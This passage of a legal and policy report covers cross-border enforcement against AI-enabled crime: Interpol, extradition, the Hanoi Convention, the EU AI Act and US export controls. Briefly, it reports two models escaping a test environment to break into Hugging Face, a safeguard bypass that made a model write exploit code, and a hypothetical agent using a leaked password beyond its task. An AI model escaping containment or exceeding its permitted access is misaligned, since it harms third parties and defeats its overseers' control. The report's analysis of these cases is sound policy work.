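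Jetton was less optimistic about this contest than the technology executives he met at a conference in Riyadh in 2025. He told The Cipher Brief that criminals usually adopt new technology faster than police do.

### Did the crime return?

Scam centres are the best available test of these operations because Interpol has targeted them repeatedly. The centres are compounds where gangs run online fraud, often using workers who were lured by traffickers with false job offers and are held by force. In 2024 Interpol coordinated an operation against this kind of fraud in 116 countries and territories, and police arrested more than 2,500 people. A year later Interpol still described the centres as a growing threat and reported that traffickers had taken victims from more than 60 countries. Rediff reported that by March 2026 the centres had spread from Southeast Asia to the Middle East, Africa and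 Latin America, and that Interpol had launched another operation, Shadow Storm.

The business therefore survived the arrests. This does not prove that the 2024 operation failed, because the centres might have spread even faster without it. The operation may also have driven some gangs abroad, which would have helped the countries they left and harmed the ones they moved to.

Interpol has had to repeat its African operations too. Red Card 2.0 targeted the same kinds of mobile-banking, investment and messaging-app scams as the first Red Card had about a year earlier. Contender 3.0, which led to 260 arrests in 14 countries in 2025, targeted romance scams, as Contender 2.0 had in 2024. The new rounds mean that enough people were committing the same offences to justify another operation, though not necessarily the same people as before.

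We cannot tell from Interpol's surveys whether crime fell. Interpol (2025) reported that cybercrime made up more than 30% of reported crime in West and East Africa. A year later, its report listed West and Southern Africa instead. East Africa's absence may not reflect progress, because only 56% of the countries there answered the later survey, and the answers are officials' estimates rather than counts of crimes.

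Judging whether the operations deterred crime requires knowing what happened after the arrests. Interpol acknowledges that online scam cases in Africa often collapse before trial because investigators lack training, tools or clear rules for collecting evidence. It advises national police to record how many cases they resolve and how often courts accept their evidence. Police could also check whether the people they arrested, or the bank accounts and websites those people used, reappear within a year or two. Interpol and the Dutch police have begun pilot programmes to rehabilitate young cyber offenders, and these could provide some of this information if the programmes follow participants for long enough.

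### How far policing can serve AI safety

Police sometimes act before the harm is complete. They froze the petroleum company's $7.9 million before the thieves could take it, and the investigation into the planned school attack may have saved lives. An investigation can also reveal how criminals got help from a model, so that its developer can block the method.

But police deal with offenders one case at a time, whereas a duty on a company can affect all of its customers at once. For example, when Nigeria required people to link their SIM cards to a national identity number, phone fraud fell significantly in 2024, according to Interpol. In 2025 the worst phone fraud in Africa shifted to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where criminals could exploit weaker identity checks.

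Safety duties on AI developers have a similar advantage and weakness. If a developer stops its model from producing abuse images, it stops every customer from making them with that model. But criminals can switch to a developer in a country with weaker rules, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. Police would still have to pursue those who switched, so policing and safety rules complement each other.

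Interpol's operations also concentrate on criminals who want money and leave out hackers who work for governments, who are among the most capable offenders. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude for a largely automated cyberattack. Jetton told The Cipher Brief that Interpol's duty of neutrality limits what it can do about such hackers. It may give the victim country some initial help, but it will not say who was responsible.

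Preventive rules matter most for harms that no arrest could repair. Police can recover part of a pensioner's stolen savings, but they could not end an epidemic by arresting the person who used a model to design the pathogen. If a model caused a disaster that nobody intended, there might be no criminal to arrest. Preventing such a disaster would depend on a regulator that could require the developer to test the model before releasing it.

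## How does one country get evidence and suspects from another?

A country that needs evidence or a suspect from abroad normally has to ask the other government, which acts under its own law and can refuse. The answer often takes months, and companies may delete computer records before it arrives. Some allied countries have agreed on faster methods, including orders sent directly to a foreign company. The Hanoi Convention would give many more countries a common procedure, but it is not yet in force.

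### Requesting evidence

In the hypothetical case from the first section, a man in country C used cloned voices to defraud pensioners in country D, and a hosting firm in country B ran the voice-cloning model. D's police need the firm's logs to find out whose account was used to make the recordings.

They should first ask B to have the logs preserved, because many firms delete such records after weeks or months. B can order the firm to keep the data without handing it over yet. D then has time to make a formal request for mutual legal assistance, which usually goes like this:

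1. A prosecutor in D writes down the offence, the facts and the records she wants, in a language B accepts.
2. D's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, checks the request and sends it to its counterpart in B.
3. Lawyers in B compare the request with the treaty and their own law. They often write back with questions.
4. A prosecutor in B obtains a court order and serves it on the firm.
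5. The firm produces the logs, and B's central authority forwards them to D.

In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, an older cybercrime treaty, found that responses to requests for evidence commonly took six to 24 months. A review group set up by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to respond. If the logs from B point to an email account in another country, D has to send a new request to that country.

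B can usually refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, if helping would harm its security or other essential interests, or if it believes D wants to punish someone for their politics or religion. It can also return a request that contains too few facts. American judges, for example, require probable cause before they let police read someone's messages, and foreign prosecutors often struggle to meet that standard.

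### Requesting a suspect

Once the logs lead to the man in C, D can use a Red Notice to alert other police forces, but it needs an extradition request to bring him to trial. D sends C the arrest warrant, the charge and a statement of the facts. Some countries also require enough evidence to justify a trial. In an urgent case, C's police can arrest him before the papers arrive, and D then has a fixed period, often 40 to 60 days, to deliver them.

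A judge in C decides whether the law permits extradition, not whether the man is guilty. She checks that he is the right person, that both countries punish the conduct and that the possible sentence is long enough, commonly at least a year. She may refuse if he faces torture or an unfair trial. In many countries a minister makes the final decision, and the man can appeal during the process. If C surrenders him, D can normally try him only for the offences C agreed to.

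Extradition may take only weeks if the suspect consents, but a suspect who fights it can delay it for years. An American grand jury indicted the British hacker Gary McKinnon in November 2002 for breaking into US military and NASA computers. In October 2012 Britain's Home Secretary blocked his extradition because of the risk that he would kill himself. British prosecutors then decided not to prosecute him, so he never stood trial.

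Brazil, China and Russia are among the countries that do not extradite their own citizens. They can choose to prosecute a citizen at home instead, using evidence from abroad.

### Faster routes between countries that trust each other

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 members, including the United States and Japan but not Russia or China. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point, and members can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days. Police may read data stored in another member country without asking its government if the data is public, or if someone with lawful authority over it voluntarily agrees. For most private data, they still need mutual legal assistance.

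The convention's Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would speed this up. D's authorities could order a provider in B to name the customer behind an account. If the provider did not answer within 30 days, D would have to ask B's government to enforce the order. For traffic data, such as when and from where someone connected, B would turn D's order into one of its own, with deadlines for each step. Except in an emergency, police would still need an ordinary request for content, such as what the man typed into the model. The protocol takes effect after five ratifications. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023.

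Agreements under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 go further because they cover the content of messages, which American law otherwise generally stops US companies from giving directly to foreign police. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Under the British agreement, the UK sends an order straight to the American company, which can answer without waiting for a US court. The crime must be serious, and British authorities may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. The agreement applies to firms that process or store data for the public, so it probably covers AI companies.

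The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had issued more than 20,000 orders in the first two years. Nearly all were for intercepting live communications rather than obtaining stored records. In most of the EU, a regulation that has applied since August 2026 lets authorities in one country order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

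The United States has made few of these arrangements because they depend on each government trusting the other's courts. A police force in Ghana or Peru that wants an American chatbot's logs still has to request them through mutual legal assistance and wait its turn.

### What the Hanoi Convention would add

The Hanoi Convention is open to every state. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, each party must criminalize certain intentional acts, including hacking offences. Most of the hacking offences are also in the Budapest Convention, according to a comparison on the website ccinfo.nl.

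| Articles | Offence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Illegal access to a computer system | A hacker's AI agent enters a hospital network with a stolen password |
| 8 | Illegal interception | A spy captures private messages in transit |
| 9 and 10 | Damaging data or seriously hindering a system | A gang locks a company's files with ransomware |
| 11 | Misuse of devices | A programmer sells software built for hacking |
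| 12 | Forgery | A trader uses AI to fake an electronic contract |
| 13 | Theft or fraud | A man clones a grandson's voice to get money |
| 14 and 15 | Child sexual abuse material and grooming | An offender uses a chatbot to groom children |
| 16 | Sharing intimate images without consent | A man posts a private video of his former partner |
| 17 | Laundering the proceeds | An accomplice moves stolen cryptocurrency |

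The definitions fit some AI-made images poorly. Article 14 lets a country limit its ban to abuse images that show an existing person, so entirely artificial ones could remain legal there. Police in Operation Cumberland, the 2025 investigation of an AI abuse-image site, struggled with that gap. Article 16 covers a recording that was private when someone made it. It probably doesn't cover a fake nude generated from a woman's holiday photograph, because no private recording of her existed.

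Article 18 requires countries to penalise companies that take part in a listed offence, but each country can choose whether the penalties are criminal, civil or administrative. A hosting firm that knowingly ran servers for a ransomware gang might face prosecution in one country and only a fine in another.

Extradition under Article 37 covers only the listed offences, and the act must normally be a crime in both countries. Two countries without an extradition treaty could use the convention as one. The requested country could still refuse on its own usual grounds, but it should normally consult the other country first.

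Countries could share evidence for a much wider range of crimes than they could hand over suspects for. Articles 35 and 40 provide for sharing electronic evidence of any crime that meets the four-year threshold for a "serious crime", even if it is not on the list. The requested country can refuse on much the same grounds as under older treaties, but it must give reasons and cannot rely on bank secrecy. The only time limit in Article 40 is "as soon as possible". If the two countries already have a treaty on mutual legal assistance, they normally keep using that treaty's procedure.

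Article 41 may bring the biggest practical gain. It requires each country to run a contact point around the clock. If D's police learned on a Sunday night that B's hosting firm was about to delete its logs, they could ask B's contact point to have them preserved. B would have to keep them for at least 60 days, and usually could not insist on dual criminality at that stage. The contact points can also help find suspects, or provide data when someone's life is in danger.

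Countries may also send urgent requests through Interpol's channels and use its existing network of cybercrime contacts. INTERPOL (2024) called the convention's adoption a significant milestone, and the following year its General Assembly passed a resolution in favour of ratification.

### A break-in, a criminal model and an untested release

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to break into a bank's network and copy its customer records. She has committed illegal access under Article 7, just as if she had typed the commands herself. If the agent also disables the bank's systems, Article 10 may apply. The hard part is proving what she told the agent to do. Her instructions may be on an AI company's servers abroad. Article 27 requires that company's country to give its authorities the power to order anyone on its territory to produce stored data.

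Suppose a man trains an open-weight model to find weaknesses in company networks and write code to exploit them, then sells it on a criminal forum. Article 11 covers a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences if the seller intends buyers to commit those offences with it. A court would probably treat the model, or at least the software package containing it, as a program. The man's advertisements would be good evidence of his intent.

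But Article 11 refers only to the offences in Articles 7 to 10. A model adapted to write romance scams or generate child abuse images is therefore not a prohibited device, even though both fraud and abuse images are on the convention's list. Prosecutors would have to show that the seller was an accomplice to a buyer's crime. Britain's offence of supplying child abuse image generators goes further than the convention. Once both are in force, Britain could use the convention to request electronic evidence about a seller, because the offence carries a long enough maximum sentence. Countries can also opt out of most of Article 11.

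Finally, suppose a company releases a powerful general-purpose model after skipping most of its safety tests, and criminals use it to attack a water company. The developer's conduct probably falls outside the treaty, because Article 11 excludes making a program available for a purpose other than committing the hacking offences. The developer built the model for tasks such as writing software and analysing data, so it was not designed or adapted primarily for hacking. Its managers may have been careless, but they did not intend the attack.

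The managers could, however, be accomplices if they learned that a particular gang was using the model for attacks and gave the gang technical help. Knowing only that some customers will misuse a model is much weaker evidence of intent, since the makers of ordinary security software know the same about their own products.

A country could still make reckless release a crime under its own law. If it set a maximum sentence of four years or more, it could use the Hanoi Convention to ask for the developer's electronic test records from abroad. The other country could refuse because it had no such crime. The convention would not cover a request to extradite the managers, because reckless release is not one of its offences.

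### When an agent commits a crime that nobody ordered

Courts cannot convict an AI agent, so when one does something illegal, prosecutors have to find a person or, in many countries, a company whose own conduct and state of mind amount to a crime.

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to collect her competitors' prices, expecting it to read their public websites. The agent finds a leaked password and uses it to enter a competitor's private database. She did not intend the break-in, so she has probably not committed illegal access. If she notices what the agent is doing and tells it to keep copying, she becomes responsible from that point.

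A manager who suspects trouble but lets the agent run is a harder case. Suppose the agent used a stolen password last month, and she gave it the same task again and told it to get the prices any way it could. German courts, among others, can treat someone who foresees a likely crime and accepts it as having intended it. English courts generally require that the person aimed to bring about the result or saw it as nearly certain, and they treat lesser awareness as recklessness. Article 21 leaves such questions to national law, so the same manager could be guilty in one country but not in another, and dual criminality could then block her extradition.

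The agent's developer is less directly involved in the crime, because its staff chose neither the task nor the target. They would normally be accomplices only if they helped intentionally. Article 18 would not easily make the developer liable either, since it covers companies that take part in an offence, and there may be no offence if nobody had the necessary intent. The competitor could sue for its losses, and a regulator might fine the developer or the manager's employer.

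Swiss police faced an early version of this problem. In 2014 the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program a weekly bitcoin budget to buy random goods from an illegal online market, and it bought ecstasy pills, among other things. Police in St. Gallen seized the program's computer and the goods in January 2015, but prosecutors brought no charges, partly because they accepted the artistic purpose. The artists could easily foresee such a purchase because they had chosen an illegal market, but a modern agent given a harmless task could do something its user would find much harder to foresee.

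Investigators would need the agent's logs to check whether a user's claim of an accident is true. The logs could show the user's instructions, any warnings she saw and whether she approved the next step. Police can request the logs before they know whether anyone is guilty, because mutual legal assistance covers investigations as well as trials.

Governments could create an offence of recklessly operating an AI agent, aimed at users who ignore clear signs that it is breaking the law. They would have to decide which precautions are enough. An offence that is too broad could punish a small business for a fault only the developer could have found.

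### The dispute over human rights

Critics worry most about the sharing of evidence. A government can turn almost any conduct into a "serious crime" by raising the maximum sentence to four years. Suppose it sets a five-year sentence for spreading false information, then asks another country for the private messages of a journalist accused of doing so in an article. The convention would cover the request even though spreading false information is not one of its listed offences. According to Wikipedia's article on the convention, rights groups, academics and technology companies have objected to its vague definitions and to the new surveillance powers it could give repressive governments.

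Defenders of the convention can point to limits in its text. Article 6 bars governments from interpreting the convention as permitting the suppression of human rights. Article 40 lets a country refuse the request for the journalist's messages if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish her for her political opinions. Article 24 requires investigative powers to be proportionate and human rights to be protected, including when a country gathers data for a foreign government.

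These limits work best if the messages are in a country with independent courts. Article 24 leaves most of the detail to domestic law and calls for judicial or other independent review only "as appropriate". The right to refuse does not help the journalist if the country holding her messages wants to cooperate. Two authoritarian governments could already exchange such data without a treaty, so it is hard to know how much worse the convention would make her position. But it would make cooperation more routine, and because requests can stay confidential, she might never learn of the exchange.

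An outside AI safety researcher who bypasses a company's controls to show that its model is unsafe might commit illegal access under Article 7, even if she does no damage and reports the flaw. Article 11 protects people who make or hold hacking tools for authorised testing, but Article 7 has no equivalent exception. A country can narrow the illegal access offence by requiring dishonest intent. Another article encourages governments to recognise the work of security researchers but does not require them to protect it.

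The case for the convention is strongest in countries outside the Budapest system, where police have fewer partners and less equipment. For a victim in a country with no other treaty partners, even slow cooperation would be an improvement. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) lists easier sharing of electronic evidence and the 24-hour network among the convention's main features. The convention is also the first international treaty to treat sharing intimate images without consent as an offence.

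Much will depend on how openly governments review each other's conduct. Under the convention, a conference of the parties will examine how they apply it. In January 2026 the UN committee preparing for it failed to agree on the conference's rules of procedure. Members disagreed mainly about how far campaign groups and other outsiders could take part, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). One proposal would restrict mention of the situation in particular countries. If governments adopted it, a rights group might be unable to describe the journalist's case at the conference.

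### Three ratifications out of forty

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and countries can sign it until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories in July 2026. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 by 4 December. The convention still had only three ratifications, and it needs 37 more to take effect. States that miss the signing deadline can join later.

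The United States has not signed the convention. This matters more for AI than for many other subjects because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies and hold much of the evidence that foreign police would want. Even after the convention takes effect, police could not use it to request that evidence from the US government unless the United States joined.

Besides opting out of compulsory dispute settlement, the first three parties have narrowed what they accept in other ways, as the Dutch Treaty Database shows:

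- Qatar excluded Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, on the ground that they conflict with Islamic law and its own laws and values. It may punish such conduct under its own law, but it has no duty under the convention to do so.
- Azerbaijan will treat illegal access as a crime only if the intruder defeats security measures with a dishonest purpose. It will punish damage to data only if serious harm results. A person whose AI agent copied an unprotected database might therefore have committed no crime there.
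- Viet Nam declared that the convention does not apply directly in its courts, and that it will cooperate on the basis of other agreements and reciprocity. It will use the convention for extradition only with countries that do the same.

Azerbaijan has agreed to use the convention for extradition, so Azerbaijan and Viet Nam could use it to extradite suspects to each other once it is in force. A country seeking a suspect's extradition from Qatar over AI-generated abuse images would need another legal basis.

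Russia, which first proposed the treaty, also has reservations. It wanted the treaty to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but governments settled on a text mainly about hacking, fraud and related crimes, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The Russian government planned to send the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026 and attach conditions to its ratification.

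### The proposed protocol

Some governments want to add offences before anyone has used the convention. A Russian foreign ministry official told RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, that talks on a supplementary protocol are due to start in Vienna in January 2027. RAPSI also reported that a senior Russian prosecutor had called in July 2026 for AI-related definitions and a longer list of crimes.

Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla. It also covers any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computer systems. China proposes to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. A government could use these offences to pursue its critics, because officials would decide what counts as extremist or false.

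China's proposal could also make firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. A hosting company could no longer defend itself simply by showing that it had not known about a fraud, because prosecutors could ask whether it had ignored obvious signs. This change could matter to AI companies, but a developer could meet the duty to notice criminal customers without testing its models before release.

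The EU wants evidence of a gap before governments create new offences, and wants any new ones to be narrow and specific to cybercrime. Britain, Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's offences do not depend on the technology a criminal uses, so they already cover fraud committed with a cloned voice. That is a good reason not to create an offence of "using AI", but it is not a reason to reject a ban on models adapted to make abuse images, which Article 11 does not cover.

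The protocol is a long way off in any case, because the conference cannot consider adopting one until the convention has at least 60 parties. It would bind only the parties that accept it.

### The Binance theft

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI accused North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*) and linked the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking campaign. North Korea denied involvement (Radar Digital, *Binance restores 95% after US$ 6.3 billion hack*, 2026). Futurism reported that Binance found in its investigation that the hackers had hijacked an AI tool in the attack.

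If the FBI is right to blame the North Korean government, the United States has almost no chance of getting the hackers handed over, because the two countries have no diplomatic relations and no extradition treaty. North Korea signed the Hanoi Convention on 25 October 2025 but has not ratified it.

Ratification would probably make little difference. North Korea could refuse to surrender the hackers because they are its citizens. Its own prosecutors would then decide whether to charge people accused of working for the state. It could also withhold evidence by claiming that disclosure would harm its sovereignty or security.

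In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the hacking of Sony Pictures and the WannaCry ransomware attack. North Korea replied that he did not exist, and he has never appeared in an American court. The United States was able to get custody of Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman accused of laundering money, because he lived in Malaysia. Malaysian police arrested him in 2019, and Malaysia extradited him in 2021. North Korea broke off diplomatic relations with Malaysia in response.

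With the hackers out of reach, investigators went after the money. The US Secret Service began working with cryptocurrency companies within minutes of the theft. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites security experts who said about $3 billion had been frozen by 2 November. Ten days later, US authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion, according to *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The Justice Department also obtained a court order to freeze or seize $1.2 billion, according to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*. That amount may overlap with the $2.7 billion.

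Freezing money only stops people from moving it. Returning it takes further legal steps or the help of the company that controls the currency. By 2 December Binance had recovered $28 million, less than 0.5% of the loss. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called this the first major recovery.

The rest moved too fast for ordinary legal requests. According to the tracing company Elliptic, the thieves used about 12,000 cryptocurrency wallets and shifted funds to a new one every 25 seconds. Elliptic thinks they used conventional automation rather than an AI agent. Greig reported that several trading platforms argued they were decentralised and could not block transactions. The freezes succeeded where a company controlled the currency and was willing to act at once.

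The people laundering the money may be easier to reach than the hackers. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese criminal networks. China has signed the Hanoi Convention, which covers laundering, but the United States has not. American prosecutors could instead use the mutual legal assistance agreement the two countries have had since 2001. China would not extradite its own citizens, so any trial would probably have to take place there, and Chinese prosecutors would decide whether to hold one.

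## Can a government enforce its AI safety law against a foreign company?

A government can enforce its AI safety law against a foreign company if the company wants something the government controls. This is usually access to customers, but it can also be money held in the country or supplies such as computer chips. Governments built mutual legal assistance and extradition to deal with crimes, so a regulator that wants to punish a company for skipping a safety test depends mainly on this leverage.

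### When the EU AI Act covers a foreign developer

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act can therefore cover a Chinese company that offers Europeans a free download as well as an American one that sells them subscriptions.

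The Act goes further for AI systems, the products built on models. It covers a foreign provider if someone in the EU uses its system's output. It would cover a firm in Singapore that uses AI to rank job applicants for a bank in Paris, even if the firm never sells its software in France.

The Act has gaps. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission would probably have little authority over a California company that used its most capable model only for its own research, however dangerous the model was. A developer can also clearly exclude the EU from its distribution. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a European firm that builds that developer's model into a product anyway takes on the provider's duties.

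Developers of models with systemic risk, the category defined by training compute, have the heaviest duties. They must notify the Commission, test the model by attacking its safeguards, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. They can follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

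A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can send its questions to the representative instead of the developer. Under *Article 54*, a representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. The office therefore has a contact in Europe and may be warned of violations, but it can't collect a fine from the representative because the fines apply to the developer.

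### Which powers are in force

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for the results of tests for help with cyberattacks |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Have outside experts test its safeguards |
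| 93 | Request changes, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | Ask the developer to stop offering it in the EU |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Penalise a developer that gave misleading answers |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the third of these powers as the ability to restrict access. Under the milder wording of the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

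The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It left these powers on schedule, as the law firm Cooley explains, but delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

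National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, while the European Commission supervises the models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

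The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office was very cooperative before August and now expects developers to have their documents ready. He has seen the process from the developers' side because his firm represents some of them in the EU.

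Finding a breach may be harder than punishing one. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and firms that build on other companies' models. An employee in San Francisco can now send the office evidence that its staff would have no right to collect there.

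### A fine for a developer with €4 billion in turnover

Suppose the company in country A, which skipped its safety tests, sells its model in the EU and had a worldwide turnover of €4 billion last year. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €120 million, which is 3% of €4 billion.

If its turnover were €200 million, 3% would be €6 million and the €15 million cap would apply. The two caps are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The law firm Freshfields reads the percentage as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, the company would face a cap of €3 billion if its group had a turnover of €100 billion.

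The fine could be much lower. The Commission would have to show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission would then consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company had made under the code of practice. The company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

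### If the company has nothing in Europe

Inside the EU, the Commission could use national courts to collect the €120 million from the company's bank accounts or property. It could probably also claim money that European customers owed the company. If a German carmaker paid €2 million a year for access to the model, a German court could order it to pay the Commission instead.

Courts outside Europe would be unlikely to help collect the fine. Courts traditionally do not collect penalties for foreign governments, and most American states' laws on recognising foreign money judgments exclude fines. A company with no European offices, accounts or customers could therefore ignore the fine.

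European regulators have faced a similar problem in enforcing data protection law against Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database of people's faces without their consent, after Italy, Greece and France had each fined it €20 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The Dutch regulator then began examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. Personal liability might at least make them cautious about travelling to Europe.

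Most AI developers, unlike Clearview, have European business to lose. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italy got these changes without seizing anything because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back.

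If a developer kept serving Europeans and ignored both the Commission's request and the fine, authorities could turn to the internet firms that deliver its service. EU product law allows authorities to order such firms to restrict access to an online service if it poses a serious risk and nothing else would work. App stores and cloud providers with offices in Europe would find such an order hard to ignore. The restriction would stop most customers from using the model, though determined users could get around it by disguising their location.

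### How the United States forced the withdrawal of two models

Export controls let a government affect foreign companies through their suppliers. The United States can stop an American company from supplying foreigners, even if those foreigners have never been subject to American law.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

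The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed very little capability from the world. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) makes the same point.

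On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and promised to give the government early access to future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

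The legal basis was untested. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for a particular sale, usually of chip technology to a Chinese buyer, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying code or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The head of the department's export control bureau told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed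 the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

An order like this could put a company in breach of European law. The AI Office can fine a developer that refuses to let its evaluators use a model, and American rules would treat most of those evaluators as foreign nationals. If Lutnick had sent the letter after 2 August, Anthropic might have needed an American licence to obey the Commission. The Trump administration has since completed a framework for reviewing frontier models but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is not known whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The framework is officially voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies have no real choice.

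### Smuggled chips

Developers also need advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. Since 2022, the United States has required licences to sell the best ones to China. Its rules also cover many chips made in other countries, because the factories that make them use American technology.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, evaded these rules. According to the US Justice Department, between October 2024 and May 2025 he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. He faced up to ten years in prison.

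Prosecutors could reach Hsu because he lived in Texas, while the buyers in China lost at most their money and the chips agents seized. The policy behind the case was also changing. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

Chip controls are a crude way to enforce a safety rule because they depend mainly on who the buyer is and where it operates, not on how carefully it tests its models. A Chinese developer with excellent safeguards faces the same restrictions as a reckless one, so the controls give it no reason to improve. A government could instead offer chips to foreign companies that accept safety duties and cut off those that break them, but it would need inspectors who could tell which companies were complying.

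### California and New York

Two American states have safety laws for developers of frontier AI, and neither exempts foreign companies. Both laws place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

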